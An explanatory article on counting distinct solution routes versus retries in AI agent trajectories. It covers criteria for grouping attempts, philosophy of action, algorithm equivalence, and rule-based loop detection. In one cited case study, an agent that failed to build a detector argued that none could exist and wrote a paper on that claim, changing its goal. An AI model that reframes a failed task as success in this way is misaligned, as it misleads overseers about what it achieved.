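# Telling distinct routes apart in the trajectories of AI agents

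## What is a route in an agent's trajectory, and why count routes?

A route is a way of reaching an outcome; papers also call it an approach, a strategy or a path. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files, and reading the results. When an action fails, the agent usually tries something else, so the log of a long task can hold dozens of tries. Some of these take a new route, while others repeat a failed try with small changes. To count routes, researchers must decide from the log which tries share one. They use the count to infer how well an agent adapts, how widely it explores and sometimes whether it has goals at all.

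### What an agent's log contains

Logs of language models nearly always record what went in (instructions, messages), what came out (replies, requests to use a tool), and bookkeeping such as timestamps. Logs of agents may also record what the tools returned and events such as file operations and network requests, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent starts with, and the outputs include the condition that stopped the run. The routes are in the execution, which is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and errors.

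The execution repeats one small unit. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 logs from three agents that repair software, and defined a trajectory as a sequence of triples: a thought, an action and the action's result. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, write much the same thing as

τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)

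where o₀ contains the instruction and the first thing the agent observes, and r, a and o stand for the reasoning, the action and the observation at each turn.

A trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned during one run. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. For example, an agent that has to fetch a data file might write that it will download the file from the address in its instructions, run a download command, and get back a connection timeout error. The command and the error make up one step. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, instead count each thought, action and result as a separate step, so a run of 20 steps under the first definition can have 60 under theirs. Trajectory lengths from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

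An attempt is a series of one or more consecutive steps in which the agent tries to bring about the wanted outcome. Writing a script, running it and checking its output is three steps but one attempt. Majgaonkar and colleagues use a similar unit when an agent tries several times to fix a software bug. They split the run into loops that each go from diagnosis to verification, and a failed verification starts the next loop. An idea that the agent mentions in its reasoning but never acts on is not an attempt. For example, the tool in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and only the pursued directions contain attempts.

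A retry is an attempt that follows the same route as an earlier failed one. It is not always a mistake, since a connection that drops once may work the next time. A minor variant is a retry that changes details such as a parameter, the tool or the phrasing. Researchers who label agent logs already make similar distinctions. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, has separate labels for repeating an action unchanged, repeating it with other parameters, switching to another tool, and giving up the current approach for a different method. Under the labelling instructions in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), small changes of argument or target do not count as a correction if the failing strategy stays the same.

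Doing this by eye is slow. Suh and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers and engineers, who reported agent runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Some needed two hours or more to make sense of a run afterwards.

### Two made-up logs

Suppose an agent must obtain a file, but the host, the server that stores it, is offline. Nobody has forbidden the download. Two agents, A and B, each get the task once. In their logs, curl and wget are common command-line programs for downloading files, a mirror is another server that keeps copies of the host's files, and pip is a program that installs Python packages.

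| Attempt | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | curl from the host | curl from the host |
| 2 | the same command again | a search of the disk for a cached copy |
| 3 | curl with a longer timeout | a Python script that rebuilds the file from raw logs |
| 4 | wget from the host | a request to the user |
| 5 | a Python download from the host | |
| 6 | curl from mirror 1 | |
| 7 | curl from mirror 2 | |
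| 8 | wget from mirror 2 | |
| 9 | pip install of a package that contains the file | |

Each row is an attempt, which may take several steps. B's third attempt would take many, because the agent has to find the raw logs, work out their format, write the script and check its output. Both agents start with the same command and meet the same fault. An agent would stop looking for the file once it had it, so every attempt except the last in each column must have failed. The table doesn't show why the mirrors failed or whether the last attempts worked.

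A's log has more than twice as many attempts as the other. The number of routes in each log depends on the criterion for calling two attempts the same route and on how large a difference must be to count.

### Within one run and across many

In a single run like A's or B's, the agent sees what its earlier attempts returned before it chooses the next one. Many studies instead give one model the same task many times, with a fresh start each time, and count the routes across the runs. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) groups successful trajectories into classes and relates the number of classes to the number of runs allowed, so a model scores high only if it solves the task in different ways. A model that never succeeds gets zero, however varied its failures. That rule is sensible for that purpose, but it would discard nearly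 everything in the logs of A and B.

The number of routes within each run can be high even when there is no variety between runs, and vice versa. One model might work through the same four routes in the same order every time. Another might pick a different route at the start of each run and stick to it until its budget runs out. It would show several routes across runs but only one per run, so unlike the first model, it wouldn't have shown that it can change course after a failure.

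Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) keep two such scores separate in *Beyond One Path*. Their escape-room-style text game, MUTATE, gives an agent four independent trials at each scenario and blocks any solution the agent has already used. One score counts the solutions found across trials. The other rates individual attempts within a trial, including failed ones, for qualities such as originality. The two scores ranked the eight models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most solutions, 30 of a possible 56, but other models had the most developed reasoning behind their attempts.

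### Adaptation after failure

The most practical reason to count routes is to see whether an agent takes a different route when something breaks. Singh and colleagues test this directly by taking a task that an agent has already solved and changing a condition in the environment that the solution depended on, such as the installed version of a software package. They keep the instructions and grading the same and check that the task can still be solved. On their largest test set, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

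A success rate does not show what the failing agents were doing, so Singh and colleagues used a language model with labelling instructions to judge the trajectories turn by turn. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the altered condition about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had already failed. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the fault themselves. In most logs nobody knows beforehand what will break, and counting routes is an attempt to find the same difference there.

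The length of a log can't replace a count of routes, because a long log can come from an agent that is stuck or from one that kept looking. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones, which suggests that the agents were repeating themselves. But Singh and colleagues found that when the environment changed, the models that adapted better lengthened their runs by 1.4 to 2.2 turns on average, while the weaker models added less than one turn.

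A wrong count brings back the same confusion. One error is over-splitting, which means counting one route as several. If every new command counts as a new route, agent A looks far more adaptable than agent B, and an agent stuck on a dead server gets credit for each program it uses to contact that server. This is a real risk because in MUTATE, when the game blocked one principle for solving a problem, models of every family tended to swap tools within that principle instead of moving to another. The opposite error is over-merging, which means counting several routes as one. If everything in B's log is recorded as "trying to get the file", B looks no better than an agent that ran curl four times.

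The same thing happens in longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents reran experiments and added checks in response to criticism, but never dropped an approach and started over, even though automated reviews of their work were repeatedly negative. They could have restarted by launching helper agents with no memory of the failed work. Counting changes to the experiments would have made these agents look responsive. Two cases are few, but the agents used real tools, so the cases are closer to A and B than the games are.

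### Breadth of exploration

Developers also count routes to learn how wide a range of solutions a model can produce. If one solution stops working, a model that can produce others can still finish the task. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to vary its behaviour in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. When the researchers disrupted the environment, the model succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often than a conventionally trained model on tasks with known alternative solutions. It also did 8.3 points better at finishing tasks while obeying users' restrictions on where it could go. The researchers measured variety by the types of action and the places visited, so the result supports varied behaviour in general but doesn't show how many separate routes the model had.

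Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model uses while seeming to widen it. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program rewards correct answers. They estimated how many different approaches to expect among 16 correct solutions to one problem. For a model with seven billion parameters, the figure was 1.96 before training and 1.76 after standard training. Three variants designed to preserve diversity ended lower still, between 1.51 and 1.57, although they did preserve the differences they measured, such as those in wording or equations. On a smaller model, two of the three variants did slightly better than standard training, but all three stayed well below the untrained model.

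So a developer who counts surface differences may reward a model for rephrasing and believe its repertoire is growing. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to agents. A model writing a mathematical solution gets no feedback from an environment partway through, and Lee and colleagues counted only correct solutions, so nothing in their data corresponds to A's failed downloads. The risk of rewarding surface differences probably applies to agents too, and may be greater, because an agent can vary file names, options and programs as well as its wording.

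Merging too much is also harmful here, because a model that has two ways of doing a task will look as if it has only one. A developer might then spend effort training the model to do something it can already do.

### Varied means to a fixed end

William James gave an older reason to care whether the means really vary. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he took the pursuit of ends and the choice of means as the mark of mind. He compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. His end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely", whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on accidents. James knew the test had awkward cases. If acid irritates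 the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off, and if an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left. Some physiologists concluded that the frog's spinal cord was intelligent. James reported their argument but declined to say whether it was sound.

Researchers still use James's test. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow him in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and for its lower forms they require only persistence and plasticity. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, make plasticity one of three marks of a goal inside a language model. They located an internal signal for the operation that a coding model was about to write, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and transplanted it from a Python program into a C++ one. In up to 96% of cases, the model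 then wrote the same operation in C++. Most readers of an agent's log, however, would call the same operation in another language a minor variant. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of the size they studied do not reliably keep a goal when they meet an obstacle, like the wall in James's example.

For this use, over-splitting is the more serious error. If curl, wget and a Python download from the same dead server count as different means, a ten-line script that picks a download program at random would pass James's test, even though it behaves roughly like the filings against the card. Over-merging would make Romeo fail the test, because climbing the wall and walking around it would both count as "going towards Juliet".

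The goal also has to stay fixed. In one case study in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent failed to build a detector, then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper on the negative result. The study required it to write some kind of paper, which may explain the change. Whatever the reason, the agent had changed its goal, so it would be wrong to count the paper as another route to a detector.

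Even a correct count of routes may not show whether an agent was pursuing a goal it could not reach. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that some behavioural definitions of goal-directedness are too permissive when the goal is out of reach. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does as well as a mouse wandering at random. Similarly, if A had no way to produce the file, its nine failures would score the same under such a definition as nine randomly chosen commands.

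## What makes two attempts the same route?

Any two attempts differ in some way, so a researcher who counts them as one route has decided that their differences don't matter. The researcher could compare the attempts by the text of the command, the tool, the agent's stated plan, the mechanism, the assumptions behind them, or the obstacles that would stop them. Agents A and B both tried to get a file from an offline host, and their logs show how much whether two attempts count as the same route can depend on which of these six criteria the researcher uses.

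### Six criteria

Command text is the easiest criterion to apply. A's first two attempts are the same curl command, so they count as one route, and each of its other seven attempts counts as a new one. This criterion splits routes too finely, because the same command with a longer timeout counts as a new route. It can also group attempts that should be kept apart. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an agent writes its output to a directory, assuming it has permission. If the directory turns out to be read-only, the agent can restore write access and then write the file as before. A program that compared only the final commands would call this a repeat, although the agent has found and repaired the fault.

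Grouping by tool puts all of A's curl commands together, whichever server they contact. A's curl and wget downloads from the host then count as two routes, even though both fail because the host is down. A's and B's Python scripts count as one route, even though A's tries to download the file from the host and B's rebuilds it from raw logs. Python is a poor label because an agent can do almost anything with it.

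Agents usually write down what they are about to do, but these stated plans are not reliable labels for routes because the agent chooses the wording. Suppose A wrote "I'll try a different approach" before it switched from curl to wget, and B wrote the same before it searched the disk. Grouping attempts by stated plan would put these two together, even though A changed only the program. Another agent might describe everything it does as "getting the file", whichever route it takes. A stated plan is still useful evidence when a command is hard to interpret.

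The mechanism is the principle by which an attempt should produce the outcome. B's four attempts have four mechanisms: copying the file from a server, finding a copy on the disk, rebuilding the file, and asking a person for it. A's first eight attempts share one mechanism. Park and colleagues use this criterion in their text game, where the solutions to each problem differ in mechanism. The criterion's weakness is that people can describe a mechanism more or less broadly. For example, A's last attempt installs a package that contains the file. That is a new mechanism if the earlier one is described as "downloading the file from a file server", but not if it is described as "copying the file over the network".

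An assumption is a condition of the environment that must hold for an attempt to work. A's first five attempts all need the host to be up, so under this criterion curl and wget from the host share a route. Downloads from the mirrors don't share that route because they need a different server.

The last criterion is whether one obstacle would stop both attempts. It is close to the assumption criterion, since an obstacle stops an attempt by making one of its assumptions false. But one obstacle can make several assumptions false at once. If the agent's machine lost its network connection, downloads from the host and both mirrors would all fail.

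Researchers can test for obstacles experimentally. Singh and colleagues keep a change to a task only if it makes the original reference solution fail. The changes came from GPT-5.5's runs, but the models they tested ran into the altered component in at least 90.7% of runs, and at most 2.7% of runs succeeded by bypassing it. So an assumption found in one agent's log can apply to other agents too, at least on these command-line tasks.

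The table compares four pairs of attempts. A4 stands for agent A's fourth attempt, and so on.

| Pair | Same tool? | Same mechanism? | Same server must be up? | An obstacle that would stop both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, curl from the host; A4, wget from the host | no | yes | yes | the host is down |
| A1, curl from the host; A7, curl from mirror 2 | yes | yes | no | curl is missing |
| A4, wget from the host; A7, curl from mirror 2 | no | yes | no | the network is down |
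| A5, Python download; B3, Python rebuild | yes | no | no | Python is missing |

Every pair has some obstacle in common, so the obstacle criterion is of little use until the researcher decides which obstacles matter.

### Partitions and refinement

To count routes, a researcher has to divide the attempts into groups so that each attempt belongs to exactly one group. Such a division is a partition, and the number of groups is the number of routes. A relation such as "is the same route as", written ~, produces a partition only if it is an equivalence relation. That means it meets three conditions for all attempts x, y and z:

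- x ~ x (reflexivity)
- if x ~ y, then y ~ x (symmetry)
- if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z (transitivity)

One partition refines another if each of its groups lies entirely inside a group of the other. Grouping by exact command refines grouping by tool, because identical commands always use the same tool. A finer partition never has fewer groups than the one it refines.

It would be convenient if all six criteria lay on one scale from fine to coarse, but they don't. Here are A's nine attempts grouped in two ways:

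- By tool: curl {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}, wget {4, 8}, Python {5}, pip {9}
- By the server that must be up: host {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, mirror 1 {6}, mirror 2 {7, 8}, pip's package server {9}

Both groupings produce four routes, but neither is a subdivision of the other. Attempts 1 and 6 use the same tool with different servers, so only the first grouping puts them together. In attempt 4, A switched to wget but kept the same server as in attempt 1, which makes it a new route by the first grouping and a retry by the second. Two researchers could therefore both report that A took four routes and still disagree about which attempts were retries.

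The researchers could settle this by counting two attempts as the same route only if both the tool and the server match. This grouping refines both of theirs, but it has seven groups and splits A's attempts on the dead host into three routes.

### Why similarity is not enough

A more natural method is to put an attempt with an earlier one if the two differ only slightly. The trouble is that similarity isn't transitive. Suppose two attempts are similar if they differ in at most one of two details, the program and the server. Then curl from the host is similar to wget from the host, and wget from the host is similar to wget from mirror 2. But curl from the host and wget from mirror 2 differ in both details. With curl from mirror 2 added, the four attempts form a square:

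| | Host | Mirror 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **curl** | attempt 1 | attempt 7 |
| **wget** | attempt 4 | attempt 8 |

Attempts in the same row or column are similar, but attempts on a diagonal are not. If all members of a group must be similar to each other, the researcher can group the attempts by tool (the rows) or by server (the columns), and similarity gives no reason to prefer either. If a chain of similar attempts is enough to form a group, all four become one route, and so do all eight of A's downloads from the host and the mirrors.

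Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe longer chains of this kind. One starts from how Blass alphabetizes exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting the papers into place one at a time, and then merges the sorted stacks in pairs. This is the textbook algorithm mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and a different textbook algorithm, insertion sort, if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet enough slight increases turn mergesort into insertion sort. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, which stops being a heap if enough grains are removed, although there is no particular grain whose removal makes the difference.

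Agents' logs can contain such chains too. Few people would call a 31-second timeout a different route from a 30-second one. But if an agent kept extending the timeout until it was a week long, it would in effect be waiting for someone to repair the host, which is arguably a new route.

Giving each attempt exactly one label, such as the server it contacts, avoids the problem because "has the same label as" is always an equivalence relation. But labels can separate attempts that are almost identical. If a researcher labels timeouts as short or long, for example, two attempts with nearly equal timeouts may fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. This is tolerable if the researcher chooses the cutoff before seeing the results and few attempts fall near it. Lee and colleagues leave a similar cutoff unspecified in mathematics, where they count solutions as different approaches only if the solutions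 diverge "meaningfully".

### One action, several descriptions

An attempt's label depends on how we describe it, and every attempt can be accurately described in many ways. In attempt 1, for example, we can say that A ran curl, that it tried to contact the host, or that it tried to download the file. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether descriptions like these refer to one act or several.

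*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) defends the view that when Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, the stabbing and the killing were one act. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had counted them as two events, because stabbing and killing are different properties. In an essay first published in 1969, Davidson agreed that some stabbings are not killings, but replied that this one led to Caesar's death and so was a killing. After stabbing Caesar, Brutus did not have to do anything more to kill him. Davidson proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave up this criterion and joined W. V. O. Quine in identifying events by their location in space and time.

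Alvin Goldman took the opposite view, as *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) explains. For Goldman, flipping a switch and turning on the light are two acts, because a person turns on the light by flipping the switch, and nobody does an act by means of itself. Such acts also seem to have different effects. Pulling a trigger causes the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing the victim caused the gun to go off. Davidson's defenders can answer that this only sounds wrong, since the killing consisted in pulling the trigger. *Actions and Events* (1975) takes a middle position. It treats flipping the switch and turning on the light as distinct because one causes the other, but reddening and reddening slowly as a single event.

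These philosophers were asking about single events, so their views don't settle when two attempts share a route. Davidson held that identical events occupy the same period of time, so A's first two attempts are two events even though their commands are identical. A route, however, is a kind of attempt, and many attempts can belong to it. Davidson's view is still a useful reminder that an attempt with several descriptions is only one attempt.

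Goldman's account is useful because it orders the descriptions. A tried to download the file by trying to contact the host, and tried to contact the host by running curl. A's wget attempt differs from the curl attempt only at the lowest level, the command A ran. Whether the two attempts share a route therefore depends on the level at which the researcher compares them.

### Is there one right level?

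Computer scientists face the same choice with algorithms. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that would show when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation exists. Besides the chains of small changes, they point out that people disagree about particular cases and that the answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for.

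Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. One version uses division. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18 and gets remainder 12, then 18 by 12 and gets remainder 6, then 12 by 6 and gets remainder 0, so the answer is 6. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Most mathematicians would call both versions Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can carry it out.

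People's interests can also affect whether they count two attempts as the same route. Blass and colleagues note that the inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are really the same. A developer who wants a high route count has an incentive to count similar attempts as different routes.

Whether two methods count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison, even when nobody has a stake in the result. For example, a program that needs another program's output can store all of it, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. An engineer working under strict limits on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, while one with plenty of both can call the difference an implementation detail. A mathematician who wants to extend the method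 to new problems cares mostly about the idea behind it. That isn't a firm standard either, since Blass and colleagues do not guarantee that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, objects to using an equivalence relation at all, because the relation between two algorithms can run in only one direction. Every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false, because a program can find the remainder in other ways. Routes are often nested similarly. Using curl on the host is one way of downloading from a server, which is one way of getting the file. A researcher has to choose a level before counting, or the same attempt will count several times.

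In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky proposed one equivalence relation on programs but admitted that the choice was subjective. Blass and colleagues criticised the paper. Yanofsky accepts much of what they say in the best reply to them, *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), which studies the whole range of possible relations. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. A relation in between might, for example, ignore the order in which a program runs two unrelated processes.

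Yanofsky compares these relations by asking which programs can replace each other without changing the function. If every program counts as its own algorithm, no program can replace another. Coarser relations allow more replacements. The proofs cover only programs for primitive recursive functions, a restricted class, but they show that a criterion can be chosen to suit a purpose and still have exact consequences.

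This answers the points about disagreement and purpose well. It does not deal with the chains of small changes, because Yanofsky starts from equivalence relations, which assume sharp boundaries. That gap matters less for counting routes than it might seem, because a researcher with one definite question doesn't need the all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm" that Blass and colleagues say does not exist.

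The negative result probably applies even more strongly to agents that use tools, because they interact with their environment at every step. Blass and colleagues considered only programs that don't interact with anything while they run, reasoning that if no relation suits this simple case, none will suit a wider class. They add that interaction makes further differences important, such as which software libraries a program calls.

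### Which assumptions count?

A researcher who uses the assumption criterion still has to choose how finely to apply it. A download with curl depends on many conditions: the machine has curl, the network works, the host answers before the timeout, the file is at the expected address, and the disk has room for it. If two attempts must share all their assumptions to count as the same route, curl and wget become separate routes again. If one shared assumption is enough, nearly all attempts count as the same route because they need disk space.

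A better method is to fix a list of relevant assumptions in advance. Let L be the list, and let D(x) be the set of assumptions on which attempt x depends. Then x and y share a route if and only if

D(x) ∩ L = D(y) ∩ L

where ∩ means the assumptions that appear in both sets. In words, the two attempts depend on exactly the same items on the list. This is an equivalence relation, and adding an assumption to L either leaves the partition unchanged or refines it.

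A's first attempt needed the host to be up and to answer quickly. Its third, curl with a longer timeout, still needed the host to be up but didn't need a quick answer. The third attempt is a retry of the same route if L contains only "the host is up", but a separate route if L also contains "the host answers quickly".

Both lists are reasonable. If the first attempt ended in a timeout error, A didn't yet know whether the host was slow or offline, and a longer timeout was a sensible way to find out. A reader of the log who knows the host was offline may be too quick to dismiss the third attempt. The case for the wget and Python downloads that followed is weaker, because by then A had good evidence that the host wasn't responding at all.

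Researchers can also make the list less dependent on what they happen to notice. Singh and colleagues sort their changes to the environment into four kinds: what the agent observes, how it can act, which actions the environment permits and how the environment responds. They use these categories to design faults, but the categories could also help someone draw up L.

### Matching the criterion to the use

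The assumption criterion fits best for measuring adaptation after failure, provided the list of assumptions includes the condition that broke. Here that condition is "the host is up". B stopped depending on it in its second attempt, and A only in its sixth. Counting tools would hide this difference, because A had already used three programs by its fifth attempt. However, someone has to work out what broke, and an agent's log may not show it.

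A developer who wants to know how wide a range of routes a model can take is usually worried about future obstacles. The obstacle criterion works well if the developer can list the likely ones. If the model had to work without a network, for example, all nine of A's attempts would be useless, but B's disk search and rebuild could still run. If nobody can predict the obstacles, mechanism is a reasonable substitute, because attempts that work by different principles probably share fewer weak points. However, B's disk search and rebuild would both fail if the disk were unreadable.

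For James's test, which looks for varied means to a fixed end, mechanism seems the safest criterion, because counting one route as several is the more serious error. A short script that worked through a fixed list of mirrors would appear to find a new means after every failure under the assumption criterion, but would have only one under the mechanism criterion. If we describe the mechanism too broadly, however, even Romeo would fail the test, because all his attempts would count as the same means.

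## Which retries can be found by rule?

A program can find some retries without a language model by using a rule for when two entries in an agent's log match. Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they catch only a narrow range of retries. On agent A's log, the simplest rule finds only one retry, the second curl command.

### Identical calls

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the command to run or the query to search for. Under exact matching, a call is a repeat if an earlier call had the same name and arguments.

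Developers catch stuck agents with versions of this rule that differ in how far apart the matching calls may be. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* flags two identical calls in a row. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call with the 20 most recent ones. If an agent alternates between a failing download and a check of its network connection, no two consecutive calls match, so only the second version finds the repeats.

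*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted the tasks in which an agent made the same call more than once. When Gemini-3-Flash planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. This rose to 66.9% on one of them when the search tool returned only its top result.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used a stricter rule, which required an agent to call the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, two unnamed models, each with a command line and Python, tried to find hidden strings in security puzzles. The pattern appeared in 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's.

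The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Model F adapted better. It gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with less than 10% for Model E, so it had fewer chances to repeat itself. The rule also ignores what the calls returned. In Seah and colleagues' example, the agent submitted "HEAD NORTH" three times, which would be progress if each submission moved it one square north.

Some exact repeats may be copying rather than a decision to try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave small language models a log with a failed call and its error message. The models repeated the call token for token on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure was in the log. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the main cause was the text of the call. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect weakened as size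 increased, so it may matter less in larger agents.

### The same call with the same result

An identical call can be useful if something has changed since the last one. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, therefore compare results as well as calls. They give each step t a signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where aₜ is the tool call and oₜ is the observation that came back. The function κ canonicalises the call, which means that it rewrites the call in a standard form so that trivial differences disappear. Here it removes only differences in whitespace and in the order of the arguments. The observations must match byte for byte. A step is a looping action if any earlier step in the run has the same signature.

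In one log, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The second and third searches were looping actions. If the agent had marked the server before searching again, the same search would have returned a different result and would not have been a looping action.

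This distinction affects many steps. When Qwen3-8B worked on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, 29.9% of its repeated calls returned something new. In those runs, summaries replaced the older parts of the log. The model looped in 57.3% of tasks with summaries and in 29.0% with the full log.

Runs that contain loops fail more often, but some still succeed. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that didn't. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm loops do. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as repeated from the third time the agent takes it in the same state. It found repeats in 44 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, and the agent still completed 14 of those 44.

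An agent can get a new result while still retrying a failed route. If a download first times out and then gets a "connection refused" error, the second attempt is still a retry. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full log, tasks with a repeated call that returned something new had twice the odds of failure of other tasks. For exact loops, the odds were 1.62 times as high.

Requiring identical results can also miss retries in command-line logs. Curl's timeout message, for example, can include the number of milliseconds it waited. If A's first two attempts waited 30,001 and 30,002 milliseconds, their signatures would differ, and the rule would find no retries in A's log.

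### Cycles of states

An agent can also return to an earlier state through several different actions. *TIDE* (2026) detects these cycles from the state of the environment, such as which room the agent is in and what it is carrying. A cycle is a stretch of the run that begins and ends in the same state and visits no state twice in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle by itself.

One cycle is not a fault, because an agent may go back to a room to try another door. A loop is a cycle that comes immediately after an identical one, with the same states and actions. The Loop Ratio is the share of actions that the agent spends in loops:

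LR = Σ (j − i) / total number of actions

where the sum runs over all loops, and i and j are the positions at which each loop starts and ends. The first pass through a cycle doesn't count. Suppose an agent in a text game takes ten actions:

| Actions | What happens | Loop actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | It walks from the hall to the kitchen and back | 0 |
| 3–4 | It does the same again | 2 |
| 5 | It goes to the bedroom | 0 |
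| 6 | It tries a locked drawer, and nothing changes | 0 |
| 7–8 | It tries the drawer twice more | 2 |
| 9–10 | It takes a key from a shelf and unlocks the drawer | 0 |

The Loop Ratio is 4/10, or 40%.

On longer walks, the formula can overcount loop actions. If the agent goes from the hall to the kitchen and back four times, the cycles from kitchen to kitchen overlap with those from hall to hall, and the formula counts ten loop actions in a run of eight actions. The pseudocode in *TIDE* can undercount them. It stores only the latest cycle, so it would miss the walk in actions 3–4 and give 20% for the table. If the code behind the published ratios works the same way, those ratios cover only single actions that the agent repeated without effect.

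The ratios vary greatly between environments and models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a ratio of 32.0% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, but 0.3% in ALFWorld. Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% in any of the five main environments. Loops also occur outside games. In recorded runs of agents that operate phones and computers, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a ratio of 44.8% on Android tasks and 21.3% on desktop tasks.

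State cycles are harder to use for agents like A and B, because a log rarely shows the whole state of a computer, let alone a remote server. The definition can also miss repeats. If A had alternated between curl and a command that lists files, and neither changed anything, each command would be its own cycle. No cycle would match the one just before it, so the Loop Ratio would be zero. Chen and colleagues' signature would find these repeats if the results were identical.

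### Ordinary work that looks like retrying

A looser rule finds more retries but also counts steps that aren't retries. *How often does Claude retry a tool call?* examined 46 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Counting every repeated use of a tool as a retry produced 155 hits, of which 119 involved no error. In one of these cases, the agent read GitHub issues 465 to 469 in order, and every call succeeded.

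The article's rule counts a call as a retry only if an earlier call to the same tool returned an error. This removes the 119 false hits but misses some real retries, because a command can finish without an error and still produce the wrong output.

Even with this condition, the rule merges too many calls to count routes accurately. Many agents run every command through a single tool, often called Bash. Because B's disk search and its rebuild of the file would then be Bash calls, like the failed curl command, the rule would label them retries of that command and B would look as stuck as A.

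### Retries in different words

Exact rules make the opposite error when an agent rewords a failed request. The best evidence of how often agents do this comes from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a search service. The researchers divided the requests into sessions and had a language model label how each query in a sample of sessions differed from the one before. The table covers about 339,000 changes. Shared results are the documents returned by both queries, as a percentage of those returned by either.

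| Label | Example | Share of changes | Shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization: the query gets narrower | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | 23% |
| Generalization: the query gets broader | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | 23% |
| Exploration: the query moves to a related subject | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | 7% |
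| Repetition: the query means the same | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | 78% |

Exact matching would count the two Handi-Snacks queries as different calls. They have only one word in common, so even a rule that compared their words would probably miss the repetition. In another session, the agent broadened its query and narrowed it again, and then its third through eighth queries were nearly identical. Exact matching would miss all of those rewordings.

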